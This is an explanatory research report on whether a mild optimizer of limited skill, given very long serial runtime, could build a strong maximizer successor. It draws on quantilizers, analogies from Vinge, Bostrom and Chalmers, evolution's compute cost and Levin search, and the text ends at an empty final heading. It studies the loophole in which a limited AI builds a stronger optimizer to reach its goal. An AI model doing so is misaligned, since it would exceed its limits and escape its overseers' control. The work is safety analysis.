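# Can an AI make up for limited skill by running longer? Serial runtime and the ability to build strong optimizers

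## The question and the terms it needs

A mild optimizer is a proposed kind of AI system that pursues its goal only to a limited degree and does not look for the highest attainable score. The usual example, given in the entry *Mild optimization* on the forum LessWrong, is a machine whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected score, keeps going because it can nearly always do something more to raise the probability that at least one car is pink, say from 0.999 to 0.9999. Safety researchers like mild optimization because people seldom manage to write down everything they care about, and a system that searches hard for a high score tends to find the cases that the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example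 of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings and may crash the market along the way.

A request for a pink car doesn't specify who or what should paint it, so a mild optimizer might build a second machine that optimizes hard to do the job. Some rules for mild behaviour permit this, since a maximizer is a very effective means to a modest end. One reply is that this loophole doesn't matter for a system of limited skill, because such a system couldn't build a dangerous successor if it tried. The question here is whether that reply still holds if the system runs for a very long time. A system that fails at a design problem in an hour might solve it if it can work for the equivalent of ten thousand years.

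### The argument from limited skill

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered agents that are satisfied once their expected score passes a threshold, and argued that turning into a maximizer is an easy way for them to reach it. His argument depends on the original plan being complicated and the transformation being simple. The argument from limited skill denies that this condition holds. Its premises are that building an optimizer strong enough to be dangerous is a hard engineering problem, that tests show the system's skill falls well short of it, and that the system cannot do in a longer time what it cannot do in the time the tests allow. The conclusion is that its designers need not find a way to stop it from trying. The weak point is the premise about time, which is easy to leave unstated.

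The dispute is over whether a weak system can build a strong maximizer. It can certainly build a maximizer of some kind, since a few lines of code can score every option on a list and return the highest. According to *Mild optimization*, there are also many steps in reasoning where taking the top solution is no harder than taking a random good one. But such a short program is usually weak, because for any interesting problem the list of options is far too long to go through or the scores are bad predictions.

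*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some formal support for limiting capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent with a flawed goal brings about catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained agent with the same goal can still improve on the starting situation. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) raises the objection that nobody can fully know the consequences of actions, so no clear line separates capability limits that guarantee good outcomes from limits that leave gaps. Long runs make this line even harder to draw, because an hour-long test measures skill and time together, and a failure doesn't show whether the agent lacked skill or time.

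### Optimizers, quantilizers and successors

An optimizer is a process that searches among possibilities and steers towards those that score high on some measure. This definition combines two rival accounts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats search as essential, and defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the system. On this account, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle, but the person who searched for a good cap design was one. Flint's *The ground of optimization* emphasizes steering instead, and defines an optimizing system as any physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if disturbed along the way.

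The difference matters for trained models. Training is an optimizer on either account, since it searches for settings that improve a score, but the finished model may not be one. In Hubinger and colleagues' view, an image classifier is generally only a product of optimization, whereas a network that compares the likely outcomes of several plans is itself an optimizer.

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, a mild optimizer with an exact definition. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful human, would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks at random from those, in proportion to their base probabilities. If *q* is 0.1 and the human is equally likely to write any of a thousand plans, the quantilizer keeps the hundred with the highest scores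 and draws one. Each plan it keeps goes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen to a 1 in 100 chance. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) states the general rule that if the base distribution gives an action *a* the probability *D(a)*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *D(a)/q*. Setting *q* to 1 gives plain imitation of the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero the quantilizer approaches a maximizer.

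If exactly one of the thousand plans is "build a maximizer and let it do the work", the quantilizer has at most a 1 percent chance of choosing it, however well it scores. More generally, MIRI shows that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the base distribution. The protection therefore depends on the base distribution, and one modelled on people will give some probability to building an optimizer, because people do build them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, objects that such methods reduce performance too much, because they restrict a system's planning everywhere. Developers who agree have some reason to rely on limited skill instead.

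A successor is any optimizer that an AI system builds, trains or starts running. The term includes modified versions of the system itself because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues, when an agent is part of the world it acts on, so is its future self, and shaping that self is not deeply different from building another agent.

A strong optimizer is one that outperforms its own designer at reaching goals. This definition covers both modest and demanding cases, so it helps to separate three levels.

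- The one-game level: a program that beats its author at a single game. Someone who plays chess badly can write a program that looks several moves ahead, and then lose to it every time.
- The task-family level: a trained model that outperforms its designers at a family of related tasks. The makers of a model that translates between fifty languages may speak three of them.
- The general level: a system better than its designer at most things, the design of AI systems included.

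The worry about mild optimizers mostly concerns the general level, though a task-family optimizer for breaking into computers would also be dangerous. The claim that a weak system can build a strong optimizer may well be true at the one-game level but false at the general level.

### Runtime, speed and copies

Serial runtime is the number of steps a system takes one after another, where each step can use the results of earlier ones. It differs from speed, which is the number of steps per second, and from the number of copies running in parallel.

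A cryptographic puzzle shows the difference. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT published a very large number *n* and a recipe: start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after division by *n*, square that, and repeat roughly 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, illustrates this by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, spent more than three years on the calculation with an ordinary desktop processor, while a second team needed about two months on specialised hardware. Both calculations had the same serial runtime, about 80 trillion squarings, but ran at different speeds. A "speed superintelligence", a mind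 much like a human one but far faster, has the second team's kind of advantage. Rivest could get the answer quickly because he knew the two prime factors of *n*, which allow a shortcut. This report is about the reverse exchange, using more running time to make up for limited skill.

Copies can, by contrast, share the work of factoring a large number. In 1993 and 1994, more than 600 volunteers with about 1,600 machines spent six months factoring a 129-digit number from a 1977 challenge. Nearly all the work was searching for smaller numbers with a certain property, and each machine could do its part of the search without waiting for the others. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call problems "wide" if more processors speed them up and "deep" if they don't. Building a successor presumably involves both kinds of work. Training twenty candidate designs is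 wide, but deciding what to try next is deep because it depends on how those designs turned out.

Per-instance skill is what one running copy of a system can do within a short, fixed number of steps. The definition limits the steps because if "skill" meant whatever the system could do given unlimited time, a long run could never make up for a lack of it.

"More time helps" could describe two different situations. In the first, a weak system can do in a million steps everything a strong system does in a thousand. Time then replaces skill, and the argument from limited skill fails for any system left running long enough. In the second, extra steps help a capable system a lot and a poor one hardly at all. Time then only multiplies skill, so a system with very little skill stays weak. In an intermediate case, time does replace skill, but the weak system needs so many steps that the run would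 take billions of years.

### Verifiers

A verifier is anything that reliably shows whether a proposed solution is correct or how good it is. The rules of Sudoku provide one, since anyone can check a full grid in a minute. So do a computer program's tests, provided they cover what matters. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes verification at the "outcome" level, which checks only the final result, from verification at the "process" level, which checks each step.

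Verifiers matter here because a designer with limited skill must be able to recognise when it has built an optimizer better than itself. At the one-game level this is easy, because the designer can play against the program and count its own losses. At the task-family level, a set of problems with known answers is usually enough. There is no such simple test at the general level, where many of the tasks take years or have no agreed measure of success. Judging whether a successor is trustworthy is a separate, harder problem, which *Embedded Agency* discusses at length, but a system can build something dangerous without solving it.

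### How a language model runs for a long time

Most systems whose runtime researchers can now vary at will are language models. These models read and write text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. A model produces tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, so the length of its output is a fair measure of serial runtime. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Liu and colleagues treat it as a way to add serial steps.

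An agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, receives the results, and continues. Its thinking budget is the limit on the tokens, hours or attempts it can use for one task. The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. A long run produces more text than fits, so the model often summarises the older text and continues from the summary, which frees space but loses detail.

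An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent makes a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that it has made none so far. It is not the chance of failing the whole task.

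### Three ways time becomes capability

Extra steps help only if a system can turn them into better results, and the simplest way is to search more candidates. The model makes many attempts, and a verifier or a vote among the answers picks one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63 percent chance and five thousand give more than 99 percent, but more attempts don't help if *p* is zero. Copies of the model can share the attempts, which is why this is called "parallel scaling". According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), repeated sampling is the most common way of using extra computation on a finished model. The number of samples also affects how mildly a system optimizes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*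 describes building a rough quantilizer by sampling several times from a language model and returning the top output. Ten samples correspond roughly to *q* = 0.1, and each additional sample moves the system a little closer to maximizing.

A model can also use extra time to check and repair its work. It drafts a solution, looks for faults, revises, and looks again. Each round starts from the result of the last, so the work is serial. Researchers can make the model continue after it would have stopped. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), when a search agent gives its answer, the experimenters allow it more tool calls and tell it to explore other routes. For hard problems, something outside the model often does the checking. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes process reward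 models, which score the individual steps of an argument and so direct effort towards promising lines. Repair helps only if the system finds faults more reliably than it introduces them; otherwise, a longer run is about as likely to make the work worse as to improve it.

The remaining way is learning, in which something from earlier in the run persists and makes later steps more productive. What persists may be notes. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) cites a method called Reflexion, in which a model keeps written feedback from one trial to the next. It may also be a tool, such as a program the agent writes once and reuses, or a change to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The survey *Trust but Verify!* excludes weight changes from its definition of test-time scaling, but an agent with access to its own weights and enough hardware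 could make such changes, and the result would count as a successor.

Searching and repairing do not change per-instance skill, but learning can raise it. If it does, the result of a skill test done before the run is out of date.

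## Arguments from analogy: fast animals, fast humans and evolution

Long before anyone could vary how long a language model thinks, writers on AI argued about whether more time can make up for limited skill, mostly by analogy with existing minds. Imagining an animal's mind run at high speed suggests that time can't replace skill, while imagining a human mind run at high speed suggests that time helps a great deal, at least when the mind is already capable. Evolution fits neither pattern, because it has no insight and still produced both animals and people.

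### The sped-up dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether speed can make up for limited ability, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. Each week for the captors is about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who he thinks would surely find a way out. Vinge calls a very fast mind of human ability "weak superhumanity", and a mind that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years in the life of a sped-up dog (under nine hours at a million times normal speed) would add up to any human insight.

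Vinge leaves this as a question, but he clearly expects the answer to be no. Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. At normal speed, a dog never reaches a human insight, such as the proof that there is no largest prime number.
2. Running the dog faster gives it more mental steps per hour and leaves each step as it was.
3. More steps of the same kind don't accumulate into an insight that a normal dog's life never approaches.

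The argument depends mainly on the claim about accumulation, since the other two are hard to dispute. Mathematicians' steps accumulate. Nobody reaches a hard theorem in an hour, but mathematicians can write down the hour's result and start the next hour from it. A dog also learns things, such as where the food is and what a whistle means, but within a few years it has probably learned most of what it ever will. It can't write anything down or state a problem to return to later.

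In a passage on immortality in the same essay, Vinge gives a reason to doubt that steps accumulate in any mind of fixed capacity. After a few thousand years, he writes, such a mind would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person, so a mind that is to live indefinitely has to grow. Repetition is certain for a closed, deterministic machine. With *n* bits of memory, it has 2^*n* possible states, so within 2^*n* steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. This limit hardly matters in practice, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Vinge's looser claim is that a fixed mind runs out of new thoughts long before it runs out of states. That is a claim about psychology, and no one has observed a mind that old. It also doesn't cover a mind that keeps a library or can alter itself.

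A dog is also an imperfect model of a weak AI system, because it has no language, no notes, no interest in prime numbers and no way to change its own brain. A language model that is bad at designing AI systems still has language and can keep notes. Someone can therefore agree with Vinge about the dog and still expect the model to make progress in ten thousand years. The dog example makes it plausible that extra time doesn't help some minds with some problems, but it doesn't show which of the missing abilities is responsible.

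### Fast humans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Vinge's distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter from the same year, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is much the same as Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and does best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

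Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is already good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A fast human-like mind could spend subjective centuries on AI research and then build a quality superintelligence, so time would fully make up for its limited skill. But Bostrom's claim is about minds at or above the human level, and it is appealing largely because human researchers already seem able to build systems that outdo them. It is no reason to think that a fast mind well below that level would have the same indirect reach.

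Extra speed makes up for limited skill better than extra people do. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because the group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. Groups do have varied knowledge and approaches, though one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

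In the discussion under the guide, one participant reports counting significant advances in science and technology on four lists. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and the number of scientists probably rose about as much, so the total stayed roughly flat. The participant blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries, and a physicist who works on graphene says each new experiment in that field had to be much harder than the last. The figures fit both explanations, and lists of famous advances may have room for only a fixed number of entries, which would also keep the total flat. If easy discoveries do run out, a single mind running for a very long time would face the same problem, and its later centuries would yield less than its first.

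In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates speed from intelligence, so a system that only gets faster doesn't become more intelligent. He describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which human-level AI systems design faster processors, move onto them, and design the next processors sooner. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of work at the designers' own pace. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so without physical limits, speed would pass every bound within four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop this growth, but he doubts that the speed of human thought is anywhere near them.

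A speed explosion would make a run of ten thousand subjective years feasible without adding any skill. However, the systems that start it must already be good enough to design processors. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation designs a more intelligent one, could each happen without the other.

Fast thinkers might also run out of information before they run out of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) to argue that this limit is much looser than people suppose. In the story, flickering stars send Earth one bit per second for a month and a half, about 4.2 million bits in all, then stop for ten years before sending another batch. Each batch is one frame of a moving picture from outside the universe. Physicists work out a plausible geometry from the first frame, guess at the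 laws of motion after the second and correct their guess after the third. Half a billion years on Earth take only three days in the senders' world, a ratio of about sixty billion to one. By the end of those three days, humanity has broken into the senders' computer networks and built machines in their world.

Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one additional bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. But 4.2 million bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^4,200,000, and no scientist has ever come close to using data that well. More thought can therefore extract more from the same observations.

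The people in the story are clever as well as fast, so it illustrates how much time can add to great skill and is weaker evidence about limited skill. Their average IQ is 140, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and they suspect that the senders' Einsteins would rank among their own undergraduates. Even for them, thought alone is not always enough. After years of work on the first frame, they can't choose between two rival theories until the second frame arrives.

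*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) makes a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that new technology requires experiments on mechanical, biological or social systems, and that thinking faster doesn't speed these up. An AI system that designs other AI systems partly avoids this limit, because many of its experiments are computations. But these still take time on hardware, and a longer chain of thought doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

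### The universality reply

Some thinkers deny that a mind could be better than a human one in any way except speed and memory. Their view starts from the fact, which Bostrom mentions in a note to his book, that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by hand by following the rules of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger thesis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. On his view, minds past a certain threshold, which every normal human has passed and Vinge's dog has not, differ only in speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both.

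The part about computation is close to a proof. If a computer can simulate a superintelligent mind, and a person can carry out by hand whatever a computer does, then the person can eventually write down every answer the mind would give. The weakest step is the assumption that a computer can simulate the mind. Chalmers notes that the physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer can simulate even the human brain. If the assumption holds, slower machines can in principle reach every answer that a superintelligence can.

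But the time required can be absurd. Suppose a brain performs 10^15 basic operations per second, a common rough estimate. A person doing one operation per second with a pencil would have to work for about 32 million years without a mistake to simulate one second of its activity.

The person would also need the program. Carrying out a program is different from finding it, and the dispute about limited skill is entirely about finding it. A universal machine can in principle run through every possible program, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the program it is looking for. Universality in computing is also a very weak requirement. A programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory would meet it, and nobody expects such a calculator to design an AI just by being left on.

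Deutsch means something more demanding by universal explanation, but no theorem establishes it, and no accepted test shows whether a particular system has it. The evidence from human designers is ambiguous. Chalmers remarks that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person looks small, yet it seems to decide whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. A follower of Deutsch can reply that the average person would also have designed a computer, given enough centuries. That may be true, but it would show only that time can replace skill within the human range.

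### Evolution as a designer without insight

Natural selection is the strongest counterexample to the dog argument. Organisms copy themselves with random variations, and the variations that lead to more offspring become more common. Nothing in the process plans ahead or understands what it produces. Yet it turned wormlike animals with very simple nervous systems into people. Vinge estimates that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. So an optimizer with almost no per-instance skill built an optimizer that is strong at the general level.

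This result is compatible with the remark about the tape loop. Vinge's dog has the same mind for a thousand years, whereas selection replaces minds with altered ones and keeps those that do better. The example of evolution undermines the dog argument only for a system that can make modified versions of itself or of something else and tell which are improvements.

Chalmers uses evolution to argue that people can build human-level AI. Since a process without intelligence or forethought produced human intelligence, engineers who have both should be able to produce it much faster. The argument from limited skill reverses this comparison and depends on how much longer the job takes when the designer has no insight.

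#### What it cost

In a 2020 forecast of AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the amount of computation in evolution. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a 2023 review of the criticisms, the estimate covers all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which multiplies three rough numbers:

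- Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 ancestors were alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny.
- Each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, the figure for a nematode worm. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.)

The product is 10^41 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast. By this estimate, evolution used about a billion billion times as much computation. Such estimates are rough, however, and the retrospective gives the evolutionary figure as 10^45, ten thousand times the result of the calculation that Sempere quotes.

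Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, worked from neurons instead. They assumed that 10^25 neurons are alive at a time, and estimated that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take a computer running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, or very roughly 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP in total. Cotra's number is towards the lower end of that range. The range is so wide because a simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, while a detailed one can need billions. *How many neurons are there?* (2018) puts the number of living neurons at 10^23 to 10^24, which would lower the totals by a factor of ten to a hundred. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and they concluded that another century of improvement at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

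These estimates could be far too low. Sempere objects that they count only the computation for brains, when a simulated brain also needs a simulated world to react to. Simulating that world might take as little computation as the video game Minecraft, or more than any existing supercomputer can provide.

These estimates could also be far too high for a designer with any skill. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution wasted effort. It selected for resistance to parasites as well as for intelligence, kept producing the same lethal mutations, and got stuck on designs that a human would see how to improve. An engineer who avoided this waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom see no good way to tell which. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a weak AI system, which would presumably avoid some of the waste too.

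*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives one measured rate at which skill can replace computation. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the retrospective reports that efficiency actually tripled annually. At that pace, five years of researchers' ideas cut the computation needed for a given result about 240-fold. A designer without those ideas could get the same result by using about 240 times as much computation. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the 10^5- to 10^25-fold savings that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

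#### How much of it was serial

Most of evolution's search ran in parallel. Only the succession of generations is serial, and a lineage that reproduces once a year passes through 600 million generations in 600 million years. Far more organisms than that have lived on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum of between 10^30 and 10^40. A single system that tried 10^30 designs one after another, at one per second, would need about 3 × 10^22 years, which is about two trillion times the age of the universe. Evolution is therefore good evidence that blind search can produce a mind, but very weak evidence that one unskilled system could do so by running for a long time.

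Evolution's search may also have become less blind over time. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum argues that the way genomes came to be organised helped later evolutionary search. If so, even evolution didn't succeed on time and numbers alone, because its methods also improved.

#### The world as verifier

Evolution produced better minds without anyone having to recognise them, because animals with slightly more useful brains left more descendants. As Vinge puts it, the world acts as its own simulator in natural selection. The world was an excellent verifier because it tested each organism in full physical detail, and nobody had to build it.

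A weak designer of AI systems needs another source of tests. Testing successors as robots in the real world would be far too slow, since Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important evolutionary steps that way might take millions of years. But they consider it plausible that an artificial environment with tests of abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, which selects for many things besides intelligence. A weak system with a good set of graded tests might therefore be in a better position than evolution was. If its tests select for the wrong trait, however, extra time will produce a successor that excels in that trait.

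#### Whether Earth was lucky

All of these estimates come from the one planet where evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses: human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, or on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. Under either hypothesis, any observers who evolved will look back at their own history and see that evolution succeeded. If intelligence is as rare as in the second hypothesis, an unskilled designer would need 10^41 FLOP on each of about 10^1000 planets to produce a mind, rather than 10^41 FLOP in total.

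How serious this objection is depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily implies about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so the assumption practically rules out the alternative. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

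Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random member of some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Used alone, this assumption makes our own evolution uninformative, because every member of the group would observe that it had evolved. Evidence has to come from abilities that evolved outside the human line, since we would exist whether or not they had appeared. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed memory and tool use independently of humans. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The crow line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and the elephant line about 100 million years ago.

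Unskilled search therefore produced clever animals several times. Human-level intelligence appeared only once, perhaps because humans took the niche that another species might have filled. The step from a clever animal to a human may also have taken extraordinary luck, and Vinge's dog would have to make that same step. All these animals also inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and may themselves have been a lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, but is still consistent with its being exceedingly hard.

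### Whether there is a threshold

Chalmers's notation makes the disagreement more exact. *G(x)* measures how good a system *x* is at designing systems, and *G′(x)* is the highest *G* among the systems that *x* can create. If *G′(x)* is greater than *G(x)*, the system can build a better designer than itself. Chalmers calls it a "failure of takeoff" if humans cannot do this. He thinks they probably can, because they can write programs, may one day be able to simulate brains, and could then improve on the result.

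The argument from limited skill requires one more variable, the running time *t*. Let *G′(x, t)* be the best designer that *x* can create within *t* steps. There is a strict threshold if, for some systems, *G′(x, t)* never exceeds *G(x)*, however large *t* becomes. Without such a threshold, *G′(x, t)* eventually exceeds *G(x)* for every system, and the risk depends on how steeply the required time rises as skill falls. For safety, an impossibly long run is as good as a strict threshold. The dangerous case is one where the required time rises slowly, so that a system with half the skill needs only ten or a hundred times as many steps.

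Chalmers leaves open where the threshold lies, if there is one. He notes that the climb could in principle start far below the human level, if the system can improve itself or design better systems. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program designed to rewrite its own code, which nobody had implemented when Chalmers wrote. He regards humans as the clearest example of a system with this ability, and finds it far from obvious that anything less intelligent has it.

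Crossing the threshold once doesn't guarantee large gains afterward either. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 21 percent above the first designer's.

A language model partly resembles each of these cases. Like Vinge's prisoner, it can reason in words and write programs. If its weights stay fixed and its notes are poor, it may come to resemble the dog or the tape loop. If it has hardware and a good set of tests, it can generate variants and keep the best, as evolution did, though with some insight into which variants are worth trying. We can't tell from these comparisons which resemblance would matter most over a very long run.

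## What computation theory says time can replace

For problems whose solutions a machine can check, theoretical computer science shows how fast the required running time rises as a designer's skill falls. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now called universal search or Levin search, that contains no knowledge of the problem and still solves it within a constant factor of the time the best program would take. The factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it doubles with every extra bit in the length of the best program, so it is usually enormous.

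### Universal search

A program is a string of bits, so a computer can list every program in order of length. It can't run them one after another, because many programs never stop, and the first of these would block the rest. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how Levin's method avoids this by running all the programs side by side and giving each program *p*, of length *l(p)* bits, a fraction 2^−*l(p)* of the total time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half that. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) Whenever a program stops, a verifier checks its output, and the search ends with the first output that passes. The method needs the verifier because an arbitrary program can print anything.

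If some program *p* solves the problem, the search takes at most

2^*l(p)* × (the running time of *p* + the time to check its output).

Nobody has to know in advance which program this is or why it works. A computer with one processor can get the same result in rounds. In round *i*, it runs each program *p* shorter than *i* bits for 2^*i* × 2^−*l(p)* steps, where *l(p)* is the length of *p* in bits.

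Universal search counts against one premise of the argument from limited skill, that a system can't do in a longer time what it can't do in the time the tests allow. The search takes a few lines of code and contains no knowledge of how to design anything. If a strong optimizer exists as a program and a verifier can recognise it, the search will eventually find it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) points out that a universal searcher can also search for a better searcher and then use it. Protection from a weak system with no time limit therefore depends on the factor 2^*l(p)*, which is how much the search slows down for a program *p* of length *l(p)*.

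### How much time one bit is worth

Suppose the program is 100 bits long and a computer can run and check 10^18 candidates per second. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of that length, so trying them all takes about 40,000 years. Each bit the designer already knows halves that time, so knowing 40 of them leaves 60 to guess and cuts the search to about a second.

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and 10^18 candidates per second is a very generous assumption for anything that needs training and testing. If each candidate successor takes an hour to test, ten thousand years allow about 88 million tests, enough to cover 26 unknown bits. At 10^18 tests per second, the same ten thousand years cover 98 bits. Doubling the run adds one bit in either case.

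Extra computers help this search as much as extra years do, because each candidate program can be tested independently. With a thousand machines, the search can cover programs about ten bits longer in the same time. Guessing the program is therefore wide work, in the first section's terms, and only running it may be deep.

According to *The New AI*, the search can divide its time among programs using any probability distribution *P*, not just one based on program length. *P* represents the searcher's initial bias, and the slowdown for a program *p* is 1/*P(p)*. A language model provides such a distribution, since it writes some programs more often than others. If a model writes a working design once in a million attempts, finding that design is equivalent to guessing about 20 bits, even if the text is thousands of characters long. The number of bits a system still has to guess is therefore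 a natural measure of its per-instance skill. A system that has to guess 3 more bits than a good designer needs 8 times as many attempts, and one that has to guess 30 more bits needs about a billion times as many.

Achille and Soatto prove a general form of this exchange rate. The logarithm of the speed-up that a searcher gets from past data equals the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. In their example, a prompt hint containing ten well-chosen bits (a few tokens) cuts the search time about 1,024-fold. Experience helps in the same way. If a piece of code keeps turning up in successful programs, the searcher can give it a short name, which makes every later program that uses it shorter and easier to guess. However, data can't supply more bits about new tasks than it takes to describe the process that generates all the tasks.

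A searcher may therefore gain bits while it runs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes systems that adjust *P* after each task in a sequence, such as finding ever shorter paths through a maze. It also warns that earlier methods of adjustment tended to overfit, learning quirks of the old tasks that didn't help with new ones.

The search time also depends heavily on whether a verifier can confirm the missing bits a few at a time. Finding 100 bits in one go takes up to 2^100 trials. If a test can confirm each group of ten bits separately, the search takes up to 1,024 trials per group, or about 10,000 in total. Natural selection could proceed in small steps like this because organisms with small improvements already left more descendants. Designers of AI systems often can too, because a slightly better training method usually gives a slightly better score. But when an idea brings no benefit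 until every part is in place, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with its size, so the largest such idea will dominate the length of the search.

### Hutter's extension

Levin's bound multiplies the running time by 2^*l(p)* on every use. Hutter found a way to reduce the multiplier to 5. His algorithm divides the computer's time among three activities:

- With 10 percent of the time, it lists all possible mathematical proofs and keeps the programs that they show to solve the problem within a stated time limit.
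- With another 10 percent, it calculates these time limits for the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on until one finishes.

Once the algorithm has found the fastest provably correct program, it takes at most about five times as long as that program. The exponential part of the running time is added only once and is about 40 × 2^(*L*+1) × *L*² steps, where *L* is the length in bits of the proof that the program works. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, that is more than 10^300 steps. A second added term grows exponentially with the length of the program and of its time limit.

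Hutter's extension covers problems that universal search handles badly. His example is multiplying two large grids of numbers. Levin's method must check a product again and again, and with the methods known in 2002, each check took about as long as the multiplication. Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check individual outputs because it has a proof that the program is correct. But it needs an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter states that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones.

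### What would verify a general-purpose optimizer

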